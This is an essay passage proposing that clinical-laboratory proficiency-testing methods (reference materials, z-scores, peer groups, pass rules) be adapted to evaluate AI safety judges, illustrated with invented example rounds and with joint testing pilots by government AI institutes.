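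The votes also limit how well any judge can score. If a share $p_i$ of annotators call item $i$ harmful, no judge can expect to match randomly chosen annotators more often than

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max(p_i,\, 1 - p_i)$$

If annotators are unanimous on 700 items and split 60 to 40 on another 300, a judge can agree with an annotator at most 88% of the time on average. A judge that reached 88% could not improve on this measure, even though it would appear to be wrong 12% of the time.

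### The cost of keeping only firm labels

Dropping every item on which the annotators disagreed would probably remove the items on which judges differ most, so the set would no longer represent the outputs on which the choice of judge matters. It would, however, leave only firm labels and avoid marking judges down over matters of opinion.

Suppose that 900 of 1,000 ordinary outputs are clear and 100 are disputed. Two judges give different verdicts on 1% of the clear outputs and 40% of the disputed ones, so they disagree on 49 outputs, or 4.9%. A reference set filtered for agreement would be non-commutable, because it would contain only clear items, on which the judges disagree 1% of the time. If judge B flags all 40 disputed outputs on which they differ, the set would also miss almost all of the difference in severity.

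Selecting on the judges' own agreement, as Jeon and colleagues did, or on their accuracy, as in ReliableBench, has a similar effect.

Clinical laboratories face this problem with HbA1c. The purified primary material has the best-defined composition, but routine instruments can't use it directly because it behaves differently from blood. The IFCC therefore keeps it at the top of the calibration chain and makes a second material from patients' blood, to which the reference laboratories assign values.

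There is still a good argument for leaving some items out. Miller and colleagues advise researchers to exclude patient samples containing unusual substances known to disturb most procedures, because a few such samples could obscure how the material normally behaves. Researchers could reasonably exclude unintelligible outputs, or outputs that the criterion doesn't cover, for the same reason. That reason doesn't apply to disputed outputs if judges regularly see them.

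Genetics offers a useful compromise. The Genome in a Bottle consortium, led by the US standards institute NIST, publishes reference human genomes for testing programs that look for genetic variants. Each genome comes with a map of high-confidence regions, and testers normally count a program's errors only inside them. The excluded regions include many repetitive stretches of DNA, which are among the hardest to read, so a program can score very well and still make many mistakes there. But users can see from the map which parts of the genome the score covers, and the consortium has extended the map as better sequencing methods resolved harder regions.

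A reference set for judges could likewise have one part with firm labels and another with disputed labels, and state what share of ordinary outputs each part represents. The part with firm labels would be used to measure judges' errors. JudgeStressTest suggests that this part needn't be easy for judges, since human labels can be clear on outputs that most judges get wrong.

The disputed part would measure how strict a judge is. If annotators called half of the disputed items harmful on average and a judge flagged 80% of them, the judge would be stricter than the annotators, even though nobody could say which of its flags were wrong. The annotators' average is a convention, as the diabetes trial's method was, but it would give testers a common baseline for comparing judges. Unlike a difficult stretch of DNA, some of these items may never have a settled answer, because better evidence can't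 resolve a disagreement about values. Testers can still use a more specific criterion to decide how to label them.

### Secrecy and replacement

Once a reference set is public, developers may train judges on it, deliberately or by collecting it with other web text. A judge could then do well on the set without improving on anything else. The organisation that maintains the set can publish the criterion and some examples while keeping most items private. It can't hide the private items from the provider of a hosted judge, because the judge has to read them, but it can keep the labels secret and ask the provider not to store the text.

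If a judge does much better on old items than on new ones sampled and labelled in the same way, this suggests it has been exposed to the old items, and the maintainers should retire them. The maintainers may also need to replace a set that no judge has trained on, if the ordinary outputs of new target models no longer resemble it.

Laboratories face the same task when a reference material runs out. Deprez, Johansen and colleagues (2025), in *Recommendations for assessing commutability of a replacement batch*, propose a check that takes fewer resources than a full commutability study. Researchers measure the old and new batches with each measurement procedure, along with samples from at least three patients. If the difference between the batches is the same for every procedure, within a set limit, the new batch is as commutable as the old one.

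Comparing each new reference set only with the one before it can miss drift, because small biases can accumulate. If each new set shifted the gap between two judges by 1 point, five replacements could shift it by 5 points without any single comparison raising concern. The maintainers should therefore keep some of the original items private and save them for later comparisons.

The simpler check also works only if the old batch is still sound and the procedures haven't changed much. Deprez and colleagues require a full study if the producer is replacing a batch because of suspected instability. A reference set that judges have trained on is unstable in this sense, because its relation to ordinary outputs has changed for those judges. Comparing the new set with the old one would carry the distortion into the new set, so the maintainers would have to test the new set against ordinary outputs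 again. They would also have to run this test for new judges and for major updates to old ones.

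## Proficiency testing for safety judges

In 1947 W. P. Belk and F. William Sunderman published a survey of how accurately hospital laboratories carried out common blood tests. Many of the results were badly wrong. *External proficiency testing exercises* (Doxiadis and Lehmann, 2024) reports that the survey found 37 satisfactory and 35 unsatisfactory results for haemoglobin, and 60 and 43 for glucose. The laboratories had volunteered, so the average laboratory may have been worse.

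The survey grew out of an informal exchange in 1945, when Sunderman and other laboratory professionals in Pennsylvania sent each other serum samples and compared their results, according to WSLH Proficiency Testing's *The Evolution of Clinical Proficiency Testing*. The errors surprised them so much that a committee of the state medical society asked for a wider check. Peterson, Hill and colleagues (2008), in *Review of Proficiency Testing Services for Clinical Laboratories in the United States*, report that laboratories in three states then tested 12 samples, and that the poor results led the College of American Pathologists to start the first voluntary testing programme. By 1949, according to *Seventy-five years of service*, the College was sending samples to 650 participants at a time, and about 500 returned results.

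In a proficiency round, an organiser holds the answers and scores every participant on the same items. A tester who instead checks a judge against a reference set may also hold the labels, choose the settings and decide which results to publish.

### How a laboratory round works

Rules implementing the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) require US laboratories that perform anything beyond the simplest tests to take part in proficiency testing. For most of the tests on the official list, the organiser sends laboratories at least five samples three times a year.

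The laboratory doesn't know what results to expect. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Laboratory Requirements*, its usual staff must test the proficiency testing samples alongside patients' samples, by the usual method and the usual number of times. They must not discuss the results with another laboratory before the deadline. Before these rules existed, according to Peterson and colleagues, some laboratories tested each sample several times and reported the average, gave the samples to their best analyst, or compared answers with other laboratories before submitting them.

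The organiser compares each result with an assigned value, the value it treats as correct for that sample. This value may come from a reference method, a group of expert laboratories or the participants' own average. Each laboratory then receives its scores and a summary of how the others did. A laboratory with a failing score has to look for the cause, correct it and keep a record of this work for two years.

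### z-scores and En scores

The most common score is the z-score, which expresses a laboratory's error in standard deviations:

$$z = \frac{x - x_{pt}}{\sigma_{pt}}$$

Here $x$ is the laboratory's result, $x_{pt}$ is the assigned value and $\sigma_{pt}$ is a standard deviation that the organiser chooses for the round. If a blood sample has an assigned HbA1c of 6.5%, the standard deviation is 0.2 and a laboratory reports 6.8%, the laboratory's z-score is 1.5. Eurachem, a European network for analytical chemistry, gives the usual limits. A score from −2 to 2 is acceptable, a score between 2 and 3 in either direction is a warning, and a score beyond 3 in either direction is unacceptable.

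The international standard for these calculations is *Statistical methods for use in proficiency testing by interlaboratory comparison*, from ISO (2022). It lists several ways to choose $\sigma_{pt}$, including expert opinion, experience from earlier rounds and the spread of results in the current round. Using the current spread is convenient, but if every laboratory is inaccurate, the standard deviation is large and a poor result can get a good score.

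The limits also depend on the consequences of failing. According to CLN, a trade magazine for laboratories, a limit of two standard deviations would fail about 5% of laboratories on any test even if results were normally distributed. Once failure carried legal penalties, US organisers adopted a limit of three standard deviations for many tests.

The En score also takes account of how precise the laboratory says its result is:

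$$E_n = \frac{x - x_{ref}}{\sqrt{U_{lab}^2 + U_{ref}^2}}$$

$x_{ref}$ is the reference value, and the two $U$ terms are the margins of error, usually at about 95% confidence, for the laboratory's result and the reference value. A score between −1 and 1 is acceptable. Suppose the reference value is 6.5% with a margin of 0.1, and two laboratories both report 6.8%. The first states a margin of 0.3 and gets an En score of 0.95, which passes. The second states a margin of 0.2, which is too small for its error, and fails with a score of 1.34.

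### Comparison with a peer group

Because processed samples are not always commutable, organisers often compare a laboratory with its peer group, the laboratories that use similar instruments and methods. Under the US rules, when no reference method is available, the target can be the average of a peer group of at least 10 laboratories.

A peer group is good at revealing mistakes in how one laboratory uses its instrument. If 30 laboratories with the same analyser report values close to 6.5% and another reports 7.4%, that laboratory has probably calibrated its analyser badly or copied down the wrong number. But if the analyser itself reads too high, all 31 laboratories will share the error, and 30 of them will get good scores. Peterson and colleagues warn that this can affect patients' care, and cite HbA1c and LDL cholesterol as tests for which some methods were biased.

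### The US pass rules

For most tests, a laboratory must get at least 80% of the samples in a round right, so it can make one mistake in five. For matching blood for transfusion, the pass mark is 100%. What counts as right depends on the test. For HbA1c, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Proficiency Testing Programs by Specialty and Subspecialty* allows a result to differ from the target value by up to 8%, so if the target is 6.5%, any result from about 6.0% to 7.0% passes.

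Tests with a positive or negative result have no margin of error, so the organiser marks each answer right or wrong. The correct answer is the one that at least 80% of a group of 10 or more expert laboratories give, or at least 80% of all participants. If neither group reaches 80%, the organiser may leave the sample ungraded.

Failing one round leads to corrective action. Failing two rounds in a row, or two out of three, counts as unsuccessful performance. A laboratory that skips a round normally scores zero. After unsuccessful performance, the regulator may at first require only training or technical help, but it can also suspend the laboratory's certificate for that kind of test. The laboratory must then pass two consecutive rounds before the regulator considers reinstating it. A laboratory that deliberately sends its samples elsewhere for analysis can lose its certificate for at least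 a year.

With only five samples per round, a laboratory that gets 30% of samples wrong would still pass 53% of its rounds if errors are independent, and would have only a 46% chance of failing at least two of its first three. A laboratory with a 10% error rate would fail about 8% of rounds. Sending more samples would separate the two laboratories better, but blood is expensive to prepare and ship. Text costs almost nothing to send, so a round for safety judges could easily have 200 items.

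### A round for safety judges

ISO explicitly allows its proficiency testing methods to be used for assessing expert judgements and for sorting items into known categories, provided that the organiser can compare the answers objectively with a reference value or a consensus. Verdicts on AI outputs qualify if the organiser first writes down the criterion for judging them.

The participants would be groups that use judges to produce scores, such as benchmark teams, testing firms, model developers and government institutes. Before the round, each would register its usual set-up, including the judging model's version, the prompt, the cutoff and the program that reads the judge's answers. Two teams that run Llama Guard 4 with different cutoffs would enter two different judges.

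The organiser would then send every participant the same 200 requests and responses without labels. The responses should be new outputs from several target models, so that no participant could have trained a judge on them. The organiser should send the conversations in raw form and leave the formatting to the participants, so that if one team's program cuts responses off after 1,500 characters, its results show the effect.

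The assigned values would be reference labels that a panel of people set before the round began. For laboratories, the organiser often has to wait for all the results before it can calculate an average. Peterson and colleagues mention reports that laboratories had to test the next round's samples before receiving their scores from the last one. An organiser that already had the labels could send out scores on the day of the deadline.

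The report would list each participant's errors by type of hazard and show how other judges did on the same items. It could keep the participants anonymous, as laboratory schemes often do. Doxiadis and Lehmann say that early reports in their field, tissue typing for transplants, named the laboratories until privacy rules ended the practice, and they leave open whether the change was an improvement. For judges, a good compromise might name the judging model but not the team. Potential users could then avoid a poor judge, and no team would be embarrassed by a mistake in its code.

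The fix would depend on the cause. If a judge flagged refusals because it was given only the response, its user could include the request too. If one type of hazard accounted for most of its misses, the user could add a second judge for that hazard. The user should also rescore any saved outputs that the fault affected and correct the published figures.

Peer groups would help find set-up errors. Suppose 10 teams run the same version of one classifier with the same cutoff. Nine flag between 75 and 77 of the 200 items, and the tenth flags 51. The difference can't come from the classifier, so the tenth team should look for a fault in its own program. Agreement among the other nine wouldn't show that the classifier was accurate, so the report should also compare each participant's results with the reference labels.

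### Two judges with the same z-score

An organiser can calculate a judge's z-score from the number of items it flags. In an invented round of 200 items, 80 have harmful reference labels, so the assigned count is 80. The organiser has chosen a standard deviation of 4.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful items flagged, of 80 | 70 | 62 |
| Safe items flagged, of 120 | 6 | 14 |
| Total flagged | 76 | 76 |
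| z-score | −1 | −1 |
| Harmful items missed | 10 | 18 |
| Total errors | 16 | 32 |

Both judges flag 76 items and pass comfortably, but judge B makes twice as many errors as the other. In the total count of flags, its false flags offset most of the harmful items it misses, so the total hardly changes. An En score based on that total would not reflect the extra errors either.

The difference between the judges is unlikely to be chance. The table doesn't show how much their errors overlap, but the items that only judge B got wrong must outnumber those that only judge A got wrong by 16. With no overlap, McNemar's statistic is 16² / 48, or 5.3, which is above the 3.84 threshold, and any overlap would make it larger.

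The equal totals also depend on the mix of items in the round. Suppose each judge keeps its error rates from the round when scoring ordinary outputs, of which 5% are harmful. Judge A would flag 9.1% of the outputs as harmful, and judge B would flag 15.0%. Two participants with identical z-scores could therefore publish very different results about the same target model.

Adding up a judge's verdicts before scoring them loses information about individual items. Laboratories avoid this problem because they get a separate z-score for each sample. Judges need item-level scoring, which compares each verdict with that item's reference label.

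Laboratories already do this for yes-or-no tests. *External Quality Assessment for the Detection of Chlamydia trachomatis in Urine* covers nine rounds in which Belgian laboratories reported whether samples contained the bacterium. Of 2,917 results, 719 were incorrect, including 693 false negatives and only 6 false positives. Reporting only the overall accuracy of 75% would have hidden the fact that nearly all the errors were false negatives. Many of the missed samples may have contained very little of the bacterium, so the laboratories could have missed a much smaller share of their patients' infections.

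#### Setting a pass mark

The US pass mark of 80% would not work well for judges if the organiser applied it to all items together. Judge A gets 92% of the 200 items right and judge B gets 84%, so both pass. In a round with 5% harmful items, a judge that never flagged anything would score 95%.

A better rule would require 80% on the harmful items and 80% on the safe ones. Judge A passes with 87.5% and 95%. Judge B gets 88% of the safe items right but only 77.5% of the harmful ones, so it fails. But with 80 harmful items, the 95% interval around judge B's 77.5% runs from about 68% to 87%, so one narrow failure is weak evidence that a judge is below the pass mark. The US practice of looking at two failures out of three would be sensible here too.

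The right pass mark also depends on what people use the judge for, so the organiser could publish both rates and let users set their own limits.

En scores could still be useful when a participant reports an estimate of the share of harmful items. Suppose a team corrects its judge's count for known errors and estimates that 35% of the items are harmful, with a margin of 4 percentage points. The reference labels give 40%, with a margin of 2 points because some labels are doubtful. The En score is −1.12, so the team has overstated its precision. With a margin of 6 points, it would have passed. The organiser would need to cap the margin, since a team that claimed almost no precision would always pass.

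### Joint tests and comparisons so far

*Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, describes a late 2024 pilot in which the US, UK and Singapore government institutes compared their testing methods by each testing Llama 3.1 405B on the same public benchmarks. On school-level maths problems, Singapore's first result was 89.9%, while the final US and UK results were 96.4% and 94.8%. The institutes shared their code and records and found that their programs read the model's answers differently and allowed different answer lengths. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

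The pilot didn't involve safety judges, but it shows why a round should test a participant's whole set-up. Singapore's original figure would have looked plausible if no other institute had run the same test. A similar fault in a judge's program could change "harmful" verdicts to "safe" without causing an obvious error.

In the pilot, results also differed because participants chose different methods. Scores on a reading-comprehension benchmark ranged from 73.3 to 82.7, and the US institute, which scored highest, had spent extra time improving its prompts. A proficiency report would have to distinguish participants that made errors from those that chose a different method.

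A second exercise did include automated judges. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) describes tests of Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B in ten languages, on subjects such as privacy, crime and resistance to jailbreaks. Singapore ran the tests, and language models judged whether the responses were safe. Reviewers from the network's members then checked the responses in the languages they knew.

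The automated results looked fairly similar across languages, apart from outliers in categories such as privacy. But the reviewers disagreed with the judges' verdicts in several languages, especially those with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi. Similar overall rates had apparently hidden errors on individual responses, as they did for judges A and B. The network gives no count of these disagreements, and some languages had few reviewers, so it is hard to say how often the judges were wrong. The reviewers also found that the grading rules left room for interpretation even within one language, despite detailed guides.

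The network, since renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, has published advice for outside evaluators. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* recommends checking the grader for bias and comparing automated scores with human judgements on a representative sample. The guidance mainly covers tests of what models can do and excludes tests of safeguards. Its advice on graders applies equally to safety judges, but each evaluator would be checking its own judge with its own sample.

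The Artificial Analysis comparison of safety classifiers is closer to a proficiency round in its scoring. Every model classified the same 7,232 prompts from three public datasets with fixed labels. Artificial Analysis separately reports the share of unsafe prompts each model caught and the share of safe prompts it allowed. One dataset includes 250 safe prompts that contain alarming words, which makes it easy to spot a judge that reacts to vocabulary.

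NVIDIA was a partner in the comparison, and several of the classifiers are its own. Artificial Analysis says it conducted the analysis independently, but a proficiency scheme would need an organiser with no such connection. The comparison covered only users' prompts, so it doesn't show how well the classifiers judge responses. The datasets are public, so developers may have trained on them. One team ran every model, so the results don't show what mistakes others make when setting up the same classifiers.

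None of these exercises is a formal proficiency scheme. To run one, an organiser would have to combine independent participants, as in the pilot, with item-level scoring, as in the guardrail comparison, keep the labels secret, and repeat the round regularly.

### Does harm have a correct answer?

A critic could object that a blood sample contains a definite amount of glucose, while people disagree about what is harmful, so an assigned label might only be the organiser's opinion.

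Laboratories face a milder version of this problem. The measured activity of an enzyme depends on the temperature and the chemicals in the test, so interpreting a result requires knowing the method. In antibody tests, someone has to choose the minimum amount of antibody that makes a sample positive, and the US rules require the organiser to state it. The organiser of a round for judges could similarly publish a criterion, and the score would show how well a judge applied it.

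This reply works only if participants accept the criterion as relevant to them. Suppose 12 of the 80 harmful items are misinformation, which judge B's developer deliberately left out of its hazard list. Judge B flags 2 of those 12 and 60 of the other 68, which is 77.5% of all the harmful items but 88% of those in the categories it covers. The report should give both figures, because 88% is fairer to the developer but 77.5% is more useful to a researcher who wants to include misinformation.

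Some items will remain in dispute under any reasonable criterion. An organiser could apply the 80% rule used for laboratory samples and leave an item ungraded if fewer than four of five annotators agreed on its label. The organiser could still use that item to compare judges' severity.

### Special treatment of test items

Participants might try harder on a proficiency round than on their ordinary work. A team could run its judge five times and submit the majority verdict, switch to a more expensive model, or have a person check the answers. Two teams could compare verdicts before the deadline. Laboratories did versions of all these things, which is why the US rules require staff to sign a statement that they treated the samples normally.

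A statement is hard to check, but organisers can test software more directly. They can download an open classifier and run the registered set-up themselves. For a hosted moderation service, they can open an ordinary customer account and submit the items mixed with other text, so that the provider cannot easily tell which requests belong to the round. Laboratory organisers can rarely disguise their samples this way, because the samples often arrive in unusual containers and need special entries in the computer system.

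Private judges are harder to check because the organiser can't run them. The organiser could ask participants to keep complete records and inspect a few at random. It could also send a second batch of similar items without notice and compare the results. If a judge got 92% right in the announced round and 80% in the unannounced one, the difference would need an explanation.

Reusing items would create another opportunity to cheat. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), recommends keeping a large part of any test set private because developers may train on public items. A proficiency scheme could instead use mostly new items in each round and publish those items with their labels afterward, so that participants could study their mistakes. Rounds would vary in difficulty, though, so a judge's score could rise without the judge improving.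 Repeating a small set of private items in every round would help correct for this.

### When most participants are wrong

Many laboratory schemes use the participants' consensus as the correct answer, which would be risky with safety judges because they make many of the same mistakes. Suppose 12 judges assess a refusal that explains why the target model won't describe how to build a bomb. Ten flag it as harmful because of its subject. That is 83% of the participants, so under the 80% rule "harmful" would become the correct answer, and the two judges that correctly labelled it a refusal would lose a point.

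Adding more judges wouldn't solve this. Kohli's panel of nine language models was worth only about two independent votes, and a round with 30 participants might include many judges built on the same few models. The *IUPAC/CITAC Guide* (Kuselman and Fajgelj, 2010) recommends that chemistry schemes with fewer than 30 participants use certified reference materials. A better rule for safety judges would be to use human reference labels regardless of the number of participants.

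Human labels can be wrong too, and the round would help to find the mistakes. If most judges disagreed with a label, the organiser could ask new annotators to assess the item without telling them what the judges or the first panel had decided. If the new annotators confirmed the label, the item would count and would reveal an error that the judges share. If they rejected it, the organiser would correct the label and recalculate the scores. This check can't find mistakes that the judges and the annotators both make, so the organiser should also re-examine a random sample of undisputed labels.

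### Running and paying for a scheme

Labelling would be the largest cost. If five people labelled each of 200 items and took four minutes per item, a round would need about 67 hours of work, or 200 hours for three rounds a year. Writing the criterion, producing the outputs and settling disputes would take additional time. Specialists in subjects such as biological weapons would be expensive, and the organiser might have to restrict access to items on those subjects. Running a judge on 200 items would cost most participants very little.

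Laboratories fund their schemes through subscriptions. In 2007 the US government had approved 15 programmes, run by professional associations, state health departments and similar bodies, and reviewed them annually. Peterson and colleagues note that for-profit organisers could not get approval for the tests on the official list. A similar restriction would make sense for judges, because a company that sells a judge shouldn't also set the labels used to score it. Benchmark organisations that build their own judges would have the same conflict of interest.

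Government institutes are better placed to start. ISED suggests impartial bodies, including the members of the international network, keep private test sets and run evaluations with them. Several institutes have already done joint testing. But some work closely with model developers, so they would need to publish their criterion and explain how they handle complaints.

It is uncertain how much proficiency testing would improve safety judges. Doxiadis and Lehmann report that the reliability of tissue typing in a European transplant network rose from 40% in 1977 to 91% in 1981, while laboratories were taking part in regular exercises. There was no comparison group, and better methods may account for some of the rise. Peterson and colleagues report that laboratories also use test results to choose between instruments, so manufacturers tend to lose customers if they don't correct a large bias.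 Developers of safety judges would have a similar incentive if users could see which judges missed the most harm or flagged the most refusals.

Three or four institutes could run a trial without a new institution or law. They could each contribute 50 labelled outputs, exchange them without the labels, and compare their judges' verdicts item by item. For new laboratory methods, Doxiadis and Lehmann recommend running short experimental schemes with a few participants rather than waiting until a method is well established.
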